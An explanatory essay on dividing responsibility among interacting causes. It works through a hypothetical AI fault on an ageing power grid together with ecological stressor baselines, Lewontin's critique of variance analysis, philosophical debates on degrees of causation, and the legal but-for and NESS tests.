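# Apportioning blame among interacting causes of catastrophe, from extinctions to AI failures

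## What is being divided when blame is shared among causes?

Apportioning blame means dividing responsibility for a harm among its causes. Courts do it when several companies pollute one river, and ecologists do something similar when they list the reasons a species died out. The division is easy when each cause does separate damage, but it becomes hard when the causes make each other worse, because some of the damage then comes only from the combination.

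In a hypothetical electricity network, an AI system controls the flow of power. The loss from a bad day, in millions of dollars, depends on whether the AI fails and whether the network is sound or ageing.

| | Sound network | Ageing network |
|---|---|---|
| No AI fault | 0 | 20 |
| AI fault | 10 | 100 |

If the AI fails on a sound network, it causes only a few local outages. An ageing network loses 20 even without an AI failure, because worn equipment breaks. When the AI fails on the ageing network, it overloads lines that the old equipment cannot protect, and the failure spreads.

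Suppose an AI fault and an ageing network together cause a loss of 100, and a minister asks what percentage of it the AI caused. The fault alone would have caused a loss of 10 and the ageing alone a loss of 20, which leaves 70 that neither would have caused by itself. Calculating how much loss would have been avoided by removing each cause gives a total that is too high. Without the fault, the loss would have been 20, so the fault seems to account for 80. Without the ageing, it would have been 10, so the ageing seems to account for 90. Together these make 170, which is more than the whole loss. Before asking whether any rule could give the right percentages, we need to establish what they are percentages of.

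### Causes and interaction

The most common view in the sciences is that a cause is something that makes a difference to its effect. We can describe that difference with a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened had something been different, such as "had the AI worked, the loss would have been 20". In *Partial Explanations in Social Science*, the philosopher of science Northcott (2012) defines the strength of a cause as the actual outcome minus the outcome under some chosen alternative, with everything else held fixed. The AI fault on the ageing network therefore has a strength of 100 − 20 = 80, while the same fault on a sound network has a strength of only 10.

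To measure a cause's effect, investigators have to choose an alternative to compare it with. "No AI fault" might mean the same software working properly or a human operator doing the job instead, and the losses could differ between the two. Northcott compares this to a substitute in a sports team, whose effect on the match depends on which player they replace. Investigators blame a fire on a gas leak rather than on oxygen because they compare the day of the fire with ordinary days, when there is oxygen but no leak.

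Causes are additive when their joint effect equals the sum of the effects each would have alone. If the combined loss in the network had been 30, the causes would have been additive, and few people would object to attributing 10 to one and 20 to the other. Interaction is the joint effect minus that sum, here 100 − 10 − 20 = 70. It is called synergy when the joint effect is larger than the sum and antagonism when it is smaller. For example, if the AI fault and the worn equipment would mostly have blacked out the same streets, the joint loss might have been 25, and the interaction −5.

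These definitions need a stated baseline, because the sum of the separate effects is only one possible expectation. Ecologists who study how several pressures, or "stressors", act together use at least three baselines, and *Concurrent anthropogenic stressors affect plant–soil systems with different plant diversity levels* applies all three to the same experiment. If a pesticide alone kills 40% of the fish in a pond and a heatwave alone kills 50%, the additive baseline predicts that together they kill 90%. The multiplicative baseline applies the heatwave's 50% death rate only to the fish that survive the pesticide, and predicts 70%. The "dominative" baseline counts only the stronger stressor and predicts 50%. If 80% of the fish die, the interaction is antagonistic by the additive baseline and synergistic by the other two.

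The choice of baseline probably affects the findings of whole literatures. *Reconceptualizing synergism and antagonism among multiple stressors* compares two reviews, one that reported synergy in over half of its studies and another, using an additive baseline, that reported it in only a third. The paper treats differing definitions as the most likely reason for the gap, though they may not explain all of it because the reviews covered different experiments. In the network, the combined effect of 100 exceeds both the additive prediction of 30 and the dominative prediction of 20, so it counts as synergy on either scale, but the size of the interaction is 70 on the additive scale and 80 on the dominative one.

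Synergy is not the usual case either. *Effects of Biodiversity Loss on Freshwater Ecosystem Functions* found that the effects of combined stressors mostly matched a multiplicative baseline, and about 14% of the relationships were weaker than predicted. A claim that two causes amplified each other's damage therefore needs evidence.

### Portions of an effect and degrees of causing

Some effects can be divided among their causes. In *Graded causation and moral responsibility*, Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs (2024) borrow the case of two people who pick 1,000 apples between them, one picking 600 and the other 400. Each person's share is the number of apples they picked. They then describe a river in which ten units of a chemical are just enough to wipe out a species of fish. One company dumps nine units and another dumps one. The extinction can't be split into tenths to match, because the species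 is either extinct or not. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs still hold that the larger polluter contributed to a higher degree and, other things being equal, bears more responsibility.

By contrast, Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, argue that causation in a single event does not come in degrees. Suppose one person's ten litres of toxic waste all reach a lake, while all but a drop of another's evaporates. The first person caused more pollution, but on their view the difference in amounts explains the case without any notion of being "more of a cause". They add that the proposed measures of degree disagree with one another and that nothing favours one over the rest. Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, reply that a measure can be useful without being the only correct one. A scientist facing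 a hundred contributing factors needs some way to decide which to look at first.

That reply works well for research but less well for dividing a bill. Two defensible rankings of research priorities can coexist, but two defensible invoices for the same blackout would lead to a lawsuit. Money also hides the difficulty, because a payment of 100 can be split at any point, even though the 70 that came from the combination was not made up of one amount caused by the AI and another caused by the old equipment.

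### Four questions in "who is to blame?"

Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, imagines a guest who knocks over an expensive vase. The host returns from the kitchen and angrily asks who is responsible. The host wants to know what made the vase fall, whose fault it was, and perhaps who should pay. After a disaster, people also ask what to change so that it does not happen again. These four questions can have different answers.

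How much a cause contributed depends on how it changed the outcome, and storms and software can contribute as well as people. How culpable an agent was depends on other things, such as what the agent knew and had a duty to do. Talbert (2016), in *Moral Responsibility*, illustrates the distinction with a story by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart about a drunken captain who loses his ship in exceptional winter storms. Talbert supposes that a sober captain would have saved the ship and that even the drunken one would not have lost it in milder weather. The drunkenness and the storms were then both necessary for the loss, but only the captain is a candidate for moral blame.

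A taxonomy by the philosopher Nicole Vincent, summarised in Philosophical Disquisitions (2011), explains why causing a harm is never enough for culpability. Most outcomes have many causes, and singling out one agent requires a further reason, normally a duty attached to that agent's role. Both sides of the dispute about degrees agree that causation is not enough. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs tie responsibility to causal contribution, but accept that an agent can contribute a great deal and bear no responsibility, for instance because it had no reasonable alternative. Illari and colleagues defend degrees of causation, but deny that these determine degrees of moral responsibility.

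Legal liability, which determines who must pay, can differ from culpability. In 2019 a Japanese trial court acquitted two former vice-presidents of TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant, of professional negligence over the 2011 meltdown. In July 2022, 48 shareholders won a civil judgment that held former TEPCO executives liable for compensation. Japan's top court finalised the criminal acquittal in March 2025, according to AFP's *Acquittal of Fukushima operator ex-bosses finalised* (2025), and a high court overturned the civil judgment that June, as JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) records. For almost three years, the criminal and civil courts had reached opposite results about the company's former leadership without contradicting each other, because they were deciding different questions.

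Safety investigators ask what to change next time, and often refuse to address the other questions. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the United Nations aviation agency's standard for accident investigation, makes prevention the sole objective and excludes apportioning blame or liability. ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, took the same approach after the blackout of Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. In a notice in its first report, reproduced in WattClarity's *The ENTSO-E ‘Factual Report’ on ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2025), ENTSO-E stated that the report did not aim to allocate liability to any party. The final report, which ENTSO-E (2026) summarises, traces the blackout to many interacting factors, including gaps in voltage control and the disconnection of generators, and makes recommendations on each, which does not require giving each factor a percentage share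 of the blame.

The four answers all differ for the March 1989 blackout in Québec, when a solar storm disturbed the Earth's magnetic field and cut power across the province for more than nine hours. Hydro-Québec's *In March 1989, Québec experienced a blackout caused by a solar storm* explains that the province sits on a large shield of rock, which keeps the electric currents induced by such storms from flowing through the ground, so they flow through the power lines instead. *Mapping a magnetic superstorm* (2022) found that grid trouble in the United States during the same storm also clustered over electrically resistive rock. The rock made a large difference, but nobody is culpable for it. The rock cannot pay for the damage, so customers bear their own losses unless a contract or statute shifts them to someone else. Since no one can replace the rock, Hydro-Québec strengthened the grid.

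If the AI fault occurs on a network whose weakness is geological, and the four losses stay the same, the geology accounts for a difference of 90 and the fault for 80. But any culpability lies with people, perhaps with a firm that released its control software untested. The law might make that firm pay for everything or for very little. The best repair might still be to the lines, at the expense of a utility that did nothing wrong.

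People are more to blame for ageing equipment than for rock, since somebody usually decided not to replace it. Both are forms of fragility, meaning a weakness of institutions or infrastructure that existed before the triggering failure and makes the damage worse. Calling something a fragility means that it contributed to the damage, whether or not anyone was at fault.

### One event and many events

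Philosophers distinguish token causation, which concerns a particular event (did the AI fault cause this blackout?), from type causation, which concerns a general tendency (do AI faults cause blackouts?). The two questions call for different evidence. Baron and colleagues reject degrees of causation only for particular events. They find it plausible that type causes differ in strength, so that smoking could be a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity in the British population.

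Statistics about many events usually explain why some cases turned out worse than others. Imagine a region of 100 ageing networks in which the AI fails in half. Losses are 100 where it fails and 20 where it doesn't. The AI fault explains all the variation in losses, and ageing explains none because every network is ageing. In a neighbouring region, the AI fails in every network but only half of them are ageing. Losses are 100 in the ageing networks and 10 in the rest, so ageing explains all the variation. Yet a blackout with losses of 100 has the same two causes, working in the same way, in both regions.

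The geneticist Richard Lewontin raised this objection against attempts to divide human traits into genetic and environmental shares. *Diversity and its causes* recounts his point that the shares depend on which genes and environments are present in the population sampled. Northcott similarly warns that a cause's average effect across a population may blend many different individual effects and have no direct bearing on any one of them. Illari and colleagues give the example of a meal that can have opposite effects on two people's blood glucose. So if AI faults accounted for 15% of a country's outage losses over ten years, a court could not simply hold an AI company responsible for 15% of one blackout.

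Blame is hard to divide for both extinctions and technological disasters, partly because both usually have more than one cause. *The consequences of null model selection for predicting mortality from multiple stressors* notes that most ecosystems now face several stressors at once. Engineers design networks to survive single faults, so the faults that grow into disasters tend to occur alongside others. When a run of breakdowns in the United States halted flights and cash machines in November 2026, *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (Kitson, 2026) attributed them to a combination of old systems and new AI-driven repairs.

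Both are also one-off events. The table for the imaginary network lists all four losses, but after a real blackout investigators observe only one, the 100, and have to estimate the rest. The Iberian panel had 49 members, but some generator owners had kept no record of when their plants tripped, according to experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators*. One of those experts said the panel simulated the missing data.

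## Why do interacting causes have no unique shares?

Investigators could not calculate what percentage of the 100 the AI fault caused, even if they knew all four losses in the network table exactly. A wide range of percentages is consistent with those losses, and no further fact about the blackout would narrow the range to one.

### Counting the causes in different orders

The reductions in harm from removing each cause, 80 and 90, add up to 170 because each includes the 70 that occurs only when both causes are present.

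In general, let *a* be the loss from the fault alone, *b* the loss from the ageing alone and *I* the interaction, so that the whole loss is *a* + *b* + *I*. Removing the fault saves *a* + *I* and removing the ageing saves *b* + *I*, so the two savings add up to the whole loss plus *I*. They exceed the loss under synergy, fall short of it under antagonism and match it only when the causes are additive. If the fault and the worn equipment had blacked out some of the same streets, for a joint loss of 25, removing the fault would save only 5 and removing the ageing 15, which leaves 5 unaccounted for.

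Adding the causes one at a time avoids counting any loss twice. Suppose the network is sound and the AI works at first. If the fault comes first, it raises the loss from 0 to 10, and the ageing then raises it from 10 to 100. If the ageing comes first, it raises the loss from 0 to 20, and the fault then raises it from 20 to 100.

| Order of counting | Added by the AI fault | Added by the ageing | Total |
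|---|---|---|---|
| Fault first | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Ageing first | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Both rows account for the whole loss using only correct figures. The AI company's lawyers would presumably start with the fault, and the utility's lawyers with the ageing. A compromise could give the AI its own 10 plus any fraction of the 70, so its share could be anything from 10 to 80. The Shapley value, for instance, averages the AI's share over the two orders and gives it 45, but the case for averaging rests on an idea of fairness rather than on anything that happened on the power lines.

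The order in which the causes arose doesn't settle their shares. The network was ageing before the AI failed, and counting the ageing first would leave the AI with 80. But suppose the utility had installed the faulty software on a new network, which then wore out until the fault began to matter. The same two defects would have been present on the day of the blackout and blacked out the same streets, yet counting them in historical order would have given the AI only 10. Some people instead treat the older, underlying cause as the more important one. Northcott rejects that inference too. If an early event raises the probability of a disaster from 0.1 to 0.2 and a later event raises it from 0.2 to 0.7, the later event matters more, but the early event could just as easily have caused the larger increase.

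### Forces on a particle and genes in a body

Some joint effects can be divided into unique shares. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober 2010, first published in 1988) begins with a particle that gravity and electricity accelerate together. One law gives the gravitational force from the masses, another gives the electrical force from the charges, and a third converts each force into an acceleration. If gravity supplies 3 units of acceleration and electricity supplies 2 in the same direction, the particle accelerates at 5. Gravity alone would supply 3, and removing it when both forces act would take away 3, so its share is 60% whichever cause is counted first.

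Sober distinguishes how much a cause contributed from how much difference it made. The two questions have the same answer for the particle, but not for Jane, whose height depends on her genes and her environment. No law assigns some centimetres to her genes and others to her food, because neither produces any height without the other, so the question of how much her genes contributed has no answer. We can still ask how much difference they made, but only after saying which other genes she might have had, or which other people we are comparing her with.

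The two questions can also have different answers when a cause has a substitute waiting. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, retells Sober's story in which Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty while Watson stands by, ready to fire if Holmes does not. Holmes's bullet alone killed Moriarty, but Moriarty would have died without it. Sober concluded that different sciences apportion causal responsibility in different ways. Northcott disagrees, and derives both verdicts from a single formula that subtracts the outcome under an alternative from the actual outcome. If Moriarty's death counts as 1 and his survival as 0, Holmes's shot has a strength of 1 − 0 = 1 when the alternative is that nobody fires, and 1 − 1 = 0 when the alternative is that Watson fires instead.

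That disagreement matters for the philosophy of science, but it does not help the minister. Sober thinks we can assign shares to causes in mechanics but not in a case like Jane's. Northcott applies one formula to both, and for Jane it attributes her entire height to her genes and also her entire height to her environment. The blackout is more like Jane's height than like the particle. The AI overloaded the lines, the worn equipment failed to protect them, and most of the damage required both.

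### The same plant among different neighbours

Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, illustrates the problem with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each one laid. But when one man lays all the bricks and his partner only makes the mortar, comparing the quantities of brick and mortar tells us nothing about how much of the wall each man built. Lewontin concludes that once causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values" to the causes of a single event.

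Geneticists could not say how much of one person's height came from genes, so they asked instead how much of the *variation* in height across a population was associated with differences in genes. The standard tool is the analysis of variance, which splits the variation in an outcome into parts associated with each factor and a part associated with their interaction. Lewontin, writing during a dispute over the psychologist Arthur Jensen's claims about the heritability of IQ, argued that people had begun to mistake answers about variation for answers about causes.

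Northcott's paper has a fictional example, adapted from Sober, that makes the problem easy to see. A farmer grows three strains of corn with three fertilisers, and the plants reach these heights in centimetres:

| | SuperGro | FastGro | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive strain | 145 | 115 | 85 |
| Normal strain | 140 | 110 | 80 |
| Cheap strain | 135 | 105 | 75 |

Switching strains changes the height by at most 10 cm, while switching fertilisers changes it by up to 60 cm. In an analysis of variance, fertiliser accounts for about 97% of the variation. For the 145 cm plot in the corner, Northcott calculates that SuperGro made a difference of 45 cm compared with the average of the other two fertilisers, while the Expensive strain made a difference of only 7.5 cm compared with the other two strains.

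The verdict on what mattered most for the height of the plants in that plot can reverse even if their genes and soil stay the same. If the other strains on the farm were ancient ones that reach only 60 cm with SuperGro, and the other fertilisers brought the Expensive strain to 140 cm, the strain would make a difference of 85 cm to the 145 cm plants and the fertiliser a difference of 5 cm. If the comparison is instead with no usable genes, or with an environment where nothing grows, each factor gets credit for the full 145 cm.

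Lewontin's argument uses graphs called norms of reaction, which plot the trait that each genotype develops across a range of environments, such as different temperatures. When the lines for two genotypes cross, one does better in the cold and the other in the heat, so the apparent importance of genes depends on how many individuals live at each temperature. Lewontin plotted older data on the survival of fruit fly larvae at three temperatures, and many of the lines crossed. A few genotypes survived poorly at all three temperatures, but the survival of most rose or fell with temperature.

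He also warned that removing a source of variation can increase the total variation, as the blackout figures show. In a region where half the networks are ageing and the AI fails in half of each kind, the variance of the losses (their average squared distance from the mean) is about 1,569. The analysis attributes 32% of it to AI faults, 48% to ageing and 20% to their interaction. Making all the networks alike would not necessarily reduce the variance by even the 48% attributed to ageing. The variance would fall to 25 if every network were sound, but rise to 1,600 if every network were ageing.

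Lewontin allows one exception, which is when causes are additive. Each cause then makes the same difference whatever the level of the other, and the mix of cases in the population no longer distorts how the causes appear to work. He thought researchers assumed additivity too readily. They sometimes defended the assumption by pointing out that the interaction they measured was small, but a study that covers a narrow range of conditions will tend to miss interactions outside that range. In Northcott's corn example, strain and fertiliser are perfectly additive within the table, since the Expensive strain grows 10 cm taller than the Cheap one whatever the fertiliser. But without any viable genes, no corn would grow even with the best fertiliser, so the two causes interact completely across the full range.

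For practical decisions, it is often enough to compare specific alternatives. Suppose Northcott's farmer starts with a third of her plants in each strain and a third on each fertiliser. Planting only the Expensive strain would raise the average height by 5 cm, while using SuperGro on 40% of the plants and splitting the rest equally between the other fertilisers would raise it by 3 cm. If she could instead afford SuperGro on half the plants, the gain from fertiliser would be 7.5 cm, and SuperGro would be the better purchase. She can choose by comparing the options available to her, without knowing what percentage of her corn's height is due to genes.

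### Adding and multiplying

Whether two causes interact can depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose the yearly risk of a major blackout is 1 per thousand when humans control a sound network, 2 when an AI controls a sound network, 5 when humans control an ageing network, and 10 when an AI controls an ageing network. On an additive scale, the AI adds 1 and ageing adds 4, so the joint risk without interaction would be 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. The actual risk is 4 higher, which indicates synergy. On a multiplicative scale, the AI doubles the risk and ageing multiplies it by five, so the joint risk without interaction would be 1 × 2 × 5 = 10. This equals the actual risk, so there is no interaction on that scale.

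The direction of an interaction can also differ between the two scales, as it did for the fish in the pond. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) gives an example in which the risk of lung cancer is 1 per thousand for people with neither exposure, 5 for those exposed only to asbestos, 10 for those who only smoke and 35 for those with both exposures. Adding the separate effects predicts a risk of 14 for the last group and multiplying them predicts 50, so the actual figure is well above the first prediction and well below the second. Removing smoking would prevent 86% of the cases in that group and removing asbestos would prevent 71%, which again add up to more than 100%.

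Whether the forces on Sober's particle interact also depends on which effect is measured. If the particle starts from rest, gravity alone would give it a speed of 3 after one second, electricity alone a speed of 2, and both together a speed of 5. But kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so the corresponding energies are proportional to 9, 4 and 25. The forces are therefore additive for acceleration but synergistic for energy.

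Changing the scale can sometimes remove an interaction, but the resulting shares apply only on that scale. Suppose the sound network with a working AI lost 2 on an ordinary day instead of 0, with the other losses unchanged. The fault would then multiply the loss by 5 and the ageing would multiply it by 10, giving the full loss of 2 × 5 × 10 = 100. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition, the fault would account for 41% of the increase and the ageing for 59%, whatever the order of counting. In money, however, the blackout would cost 98 more than an ordinary day, and repairing the fault would save 80 of that, or 82%. The method fails with the original baseline of 0, because no multiplication turns 0 into 10.

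It makes sense to keep the additive scale for a financial loss, because customers who lost 100 million dollars need to recover dollars. Pearce and Greenland recall that epidemiologists debating these scales in the 1970s and 1980s made a similar point about public health, where the costs of a decision depend on the number of cases it causes or prevents. The choice of scale therefore complicates claims about risks more than claims about money, where the order of counting alone rules out a unique share.

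Averages can also hide an interaction that matters in an individual case. Pearce and Greenland imagine a group of two people. One falls ill if exposed to either of two hazards or to both, and the other falls ill only if exposed to both. Each hazard alone makes half the group ill and the two together make everyone ill, so the effects look additive, even though the second person's illness needed both hazards. The figures would be the same if one person were sensitive only to the first hazard and the other only to the second. So even if outage statistics showed that AI faults and ageing were additive on average, a court could not conclude that the damage from a particular blackout was divisible.

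### Does causation come in degrees?

Some philosophers think that causes can be stronger or weaker. Northcott, who defends measurable strengths, denies that they are shares of anything, so on his view the strengths of the fault and the ageing would not give us their shares. In a fictional table of earnings, a white worker with a college degree earns 7, a white worker without one earns 3, a black worker with a degree earns 3 and a black worker without one earns 2. For the worker who earns 7, having a degree and being white rather than black each made a difference of 4. Together these differences come to 8, more than the worker earns. Northcott finds nothing wrong with this. He thinks it is a mistake to imagine "a fixed pie of causal credit", since in some events several causes have a large strength and in others none does.

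In *Causal Contribution*, Kaiserman (2016) takes a position between the two camps. He holds that a factor either is or is not a cause of an event, but that causes can contribute to different extents. He analyses degree of contribution in terms of probability and has elsewhere applied the idea to partial legal liability. Baron and colleagues explain his view with two people, Alice and Bob, who together surround a tree. Neither surrounds it alone, and it makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded it more than Bob did, but she may have contributed more to surrounding it.

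Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, argues that no measure of degrees of causation can be right, because equally plausible measures conflict. In her example, a cook makes a dish mostly from black beans, though any other beans would have done, and adds a little cilantro, the only herb that gives the right taste. The beans contributed more if we measure how close each ingredient comes to being sufficient for the dish, but the cilantro contributed more if we measure how close each comes to being necessary. Sartorio sees no principled way to choose between these measures, and concludes that causation only appears to come in degrees.

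Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, replies that philosophers do not usually draw such conclusions from conflicts between theories. Utilitarians and Kantians disagree about which actions are right, and hardly anyone infers that rightness is an illusion. He also separates four things that "degrees of causation" could mean. We might compare causes that act at the same stage, such as two funny guests who make a party a success, or compare a recent cause with an earlier one. We might want to know how much influence a single cause had, without comparing it to others, or whether the effect itself was "more caused" than it could have been. Demirtas defends comparisons between causes at the same stage. He likens these to an ordinal measure, which ranks things, and the size of a single cause's influence to a cardinal measure, which gives amounts. He does not defend any particular way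 of measuring either. His thesis could therefore be true without giving the minister a percentage.

Defenders of degrees of causation also disagree about simple cases. In one of Demirtas's examples, a tank needs ten gallons of water, and Suzy pours in seven and Timmy three. Both contributions are necessary and neither is sufficient, but he thinks Suzy was more of a cause. Northcott treats the British and Prussian armies at Waterloo as equal causes of victory, assuming that neither could have beaten Napoleon alone. Removing either army changes victory to no victory, so each has a causal strength of 1, even if the British had ten times as many soldiers. The tank probably seems different because water is divisible, and seven of the ten gallons came from Suzy. But if the outcome is just whether the tank reached the required level, Suzy and Timmy are in the same position as the two armies.

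Baron and colleagues would treat the tank as they treat the polluted lake, and say only that Suzy contributed more water. They extend this strategy, which they call "cutting out the middleman", to every measure of causal strength. Whatever feature is supposed to make one cause stronger, such as a larger rise in probability, can explain the difference in responsibility directly. They describe two directors who bankrupt a company. One lost it a million dollars through mild carelessness of a common kind, and the other lost it a hundred thousand through outrageous negligence. The first is more to blame if we judge by the size of the loss, and the second if we judge by the degree of negligence. Calling either director "more of a cause" would only hide the choice between these standards.

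They also argue that nobody can combine the different measures into one overall ranking. Their argument borrows a theorem about voting by the economist Kenneth Arrow, with measures of causal strength in place of voters. They want the combined ranking to meet four conditions:

- It exists for every possible pattern of the underlying rankings.
- If every measure places one cause above another, so does the combined ranking.
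- The order of two causes does not depend on how either compares with a third.
- No single measure always decides the result.

Arrow proved that no method meets all four conditions. Ranking causes by a majority of the measures shows one way a method can fail. Suppose a blackout has three causes: an AI fault, ageing equipment and a slow staff response. One measure ranks them fault, ageing, staff; a second ranks them ageing, staff, fault; and a third ranks them staff, fault, ageing. Two of the three measures then place the fault above the ageing, two place the ageing above the staff response, and two place the staff response above the fault, so the majority gives no overall order.

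The theorem applies only when there are at least three causes to rank, since a majority vote between two causes meets all the conditions. It also uses only the order of the causes on each measure. An investigator could average the measures if they had a common unit, but it is hard to see what unit closeness to necessity and closeness to sufficiency could share. So the argument is a serious obstacle to a single overall ranking for disasters with several causes, but an investigator can still rank the causes by one chosen and stated measure.

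Illari and colleagues think a measure can be useful without being the only correct one. They also dispute Baron and colleagues' suggestion that people who give a cause a middling score in experiments may only be reporting uncertainty about whether it was a cause at all. They point to an experiment, from the same study that Baron and colleagues cite, involving several businesses that dumped waste. Some participants were completely confident that one business was a weak cause. This is good evidence that people think of causation in degrees, though they could be systematically mistaken about what they are measuring.

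Other experiments that Illari and colleagues review are a reason to be cautious about using such judgments to assign blame. If a prize requires both rolling a six and tossing heads, people rate the six as more of a cause because it was less likely. If either would have been enough, they favour the more likely event, heads. Most of the loss in the network needed both causes, so people would tend to blame the rarer one. That would be the AI while AI faults are unusual and old equipment is everywhere. If AI faults became common, the verdict could shift, even if every blackout happened in the same way.

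### When a ranking survives

In the network, the ageing ranks above the fault whether we compare the loss each would have caused alone (20 against 10) or the loss that removing each would prevent (90 against 80). The two comparisons agree for any figures, because removing one cause leaves the loss that the other would cause alone, so removing the more damaging cause prevents more loss. Switching to a logarithmic scale doesn't change the ranking either, because a larger loss has a larger logarithm. The arguments from order and scale therefore rule out exact percentages, but they don't affect the ranking when there are only two causes and the alternatives are fixed.

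Lewontin's argument also casts doubt on the ranking, because the difference a cause makes depends on the alternative it is compared with. The figure of 90 for the ageing comes from comparing the old network with a sound one. Suppose the only realistic alternative was a partial renovation, after which the same fault would have caused a loss of 40. The ageing would then have made a difference of 60, less than the fault's 80, so the fault would rank first. An inquiry that ranks causes therefore has to state which alternatives it used, and people who disagree about what the utility could have afforded may disagree about the ranking.

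Even when everyone agrees on the alternatives, adding a third cause can make two ways of ranking the causes conflict. Suppose the loss of 100 also required a slow response by staff. Without the fault, the ageing and the slow response would have caused a loss of 30. Without the ageing, the fault and the slow response would have caused a loss of 50. Removing the fault now reduces the loss by 70 and removing the ageing reduces it by only 50, although the ageing alone still causes a loss of 20 and the fault alone only 10. Sartorio found the same kind of conflict between necessity and sufficiency in the bean dish, where other beans in the pantry could have replaced the black ones. An inquiry could publish both comparisons, but it would have to choose one to rank the causes in a single list.

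## What does the but-for test settle, and where does it fail?

Under the but-for test, which courts usually apply first, an act or condition is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. In the network, 70 million of the 100 million lost came only from the combination of the AI fault and the ageing equipment. Both causes pass the test for that 70 million, because the customers affected would have kept their power if either the AI had worked or the equipment had been sound. The test doesn't rank causes or assign them percentages, so both can be causes of the whole 70 million.

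The test can also show whether carelessness caused the accident that followed it. Honoré and Gardner explain in the encyclopedia entry *Causation in the Law* that many legal systems require an injured road user to show that the motorist's negligence caused the injury, not just that the motorist caused it while driving negligently. Suppose a firm releases its grid software without testing it, and a fault in the software blacks out a town. The fault is a but-for cause of the blackout. But if the usual tests would have missed the fault, the town would have lost power anyway, so the failure to test was not a cause.

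A "yes" on the but-for test completes only the first stage of the legal inquiry. The court then decides whether the contribution was of a kind that makes the defendant responsible, and it may excuse one that was trivial or that led to the harm through an extraordinary chain of events. Honoré and Gardner report that lawyers widely regard the test as satisfactory in everyday use. They compare it to diagnosing an illness from a pattern of spots, which works even though the spots are not the illness. But the test sometimes gives a "no" for something that was plainly a cause.

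### Two fires and one house

Suppose two fires start separately, merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Neither fire passes the but-for test, because the house would have burned without it. This is called overdetermination, and it could happen in the network too. If the AI fault and the worn equipment were each enough to cut a hospital's power, the AI company could truthfully say that its fault made no difference to the hospital, and the utility could truthfully say the same about its equipment.

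A related problem, preemption, arises when one cause produces the outcome before another can. If the first fire destroys the house an hour before the second arrives, the first is obviously the cause. But the house would have burned without it, so the but-for test again fails to identify it as a cause. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2018) uses a standard example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. On a power grid, an AI might cut off a district an hour before a worn transformer would have failed and cut off the same customers.

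Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, argue that such cases are not rare, and reject several attempts to rescue the test. One is to describe the harm in more detail. The house would not have burned down *at noon* without the first fire, so the first fire now passes the test. Wright and Puppe object that investigators can pick the right details only if they already know what caused the harm. If they could choose any details, anything could count as a cause. If the harm is described as "the death of a man wearing a hat", the hat was necessary for it.

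The legal theorist Friedrich Toepel defends including the time of a death, arguing that killing someone shortens their life. Wright and Puppe answer with the example of a traveller in the desert whose enemy has poisoned his water. A second enemy, who doesn't know about the poison, empties the canteen, and the traveller dies of thirst. He may well have lived longer than if he had drunk the water, yet the second enemy caused his death.

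The philosopher John Mackie suggested treating the two fires as a group, since the house would have survived without both. Honoré and Gardner find this odd when two arsonists have never met, because they did nothing together. The group could also wrongly include a sneeze, or a fire that arrived after the house had burned down, because the house would still have survived if nothing in the group had happened. Toepel keeps the but-for test and accepts that neither of two simultaneous fires caused the house to burn down. Most courts avoid this result, some by asking instead whether each fire made a "material contribution".

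### What replaces the cause

Like a measure of causal strength, the but-for test depends on the alternative chosen. Wright and Puppe describe a driver who was going ten miles an hour over the speed limit. If he had not been speeding, he might have been driving at the limit, driving well below it, or playing golf. To choose among such alternatives, lawyers usually change only the condition at issue and leave everything else as it was. This rules out golf but does not determine exactly how fast he would have driven.

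The same problem arises for the AI. Suppose these were the losses on the ageing network under different kinds of control:

| In place of the faulty AI | Loss | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| The same AI, working properly | 20 | 80 |
| A human operator who would have made the same mistake | 100 | 0 |
| A better AI that protects weak lines | 5 | 95 |
| Nobody controlling the network | 150 | −50 |

The faulty AI caused most of the loss if we compare it with working software, and none of it if we compare it with the human operator. Compared with no control at all, it prevented a worse disaster. These results are compatible because each is the answer to a different question. A court deciding whether the developer was negligent would compare the AI with the one a careful developer would have supplied. A regulator deciding whether to allow AI control would be more interested in the comparison with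 the human operator. Hardly anyone needs the comparison with no control, in the last row, although it is the most literal reading of "without the AI".

People are most likely to dispute the third row's comparison with a better AI. If nobody had built such a system, or it cost ten times as much, the developer could reasonably deny any duty to supply it. The but-for test can't settle that dispute, since the duty determines which comparison to make. Honoré and Gardner note that because we can choose the comparison, there may sometimes be no fact of the matter about whether something was a cause. With a stabbing, for example, we might imagine no stab at all, a gentler stab, or an equally forceful one a moment later.

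### The NESS test, step by step

Wright proposed the NESS test in 1985, developing an idea from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's 1959 book on causation in the law. Puppe had independently arrived at much the same test in Germany five years earlier. A condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. For the first of the two fires that merged, the test works as follows:

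1. List the conditions that existed. They include both fires, a standing house, oxygen, dry fuel leading to the house, wind in the right direction, and the absence of heavy rain or an effective fire brigade.
2. Choose from the list a set that was enough to burn the house, such as the first fire and all the other conditions except the second fire.
3. Take the first fire out of that set. The conditions that remain, such as oxygen, fuel and wind, are not enough to burn the house.
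4. The first fire was therefore necessary to a sufficient set, which makes it a cause.

The same steps work for the second fire. Under the but-for test, the first fire is a cause only if it was necessary given everything else, including the second fire. Under the NESS test, it need only have been necessary to one sufficient set. Wright and Puppe stress that leaving the second fire out of the set does not mean pretending it never burned. If the second fire had prevented the first from reaching the house, the set in step 2 would have been incomplete.

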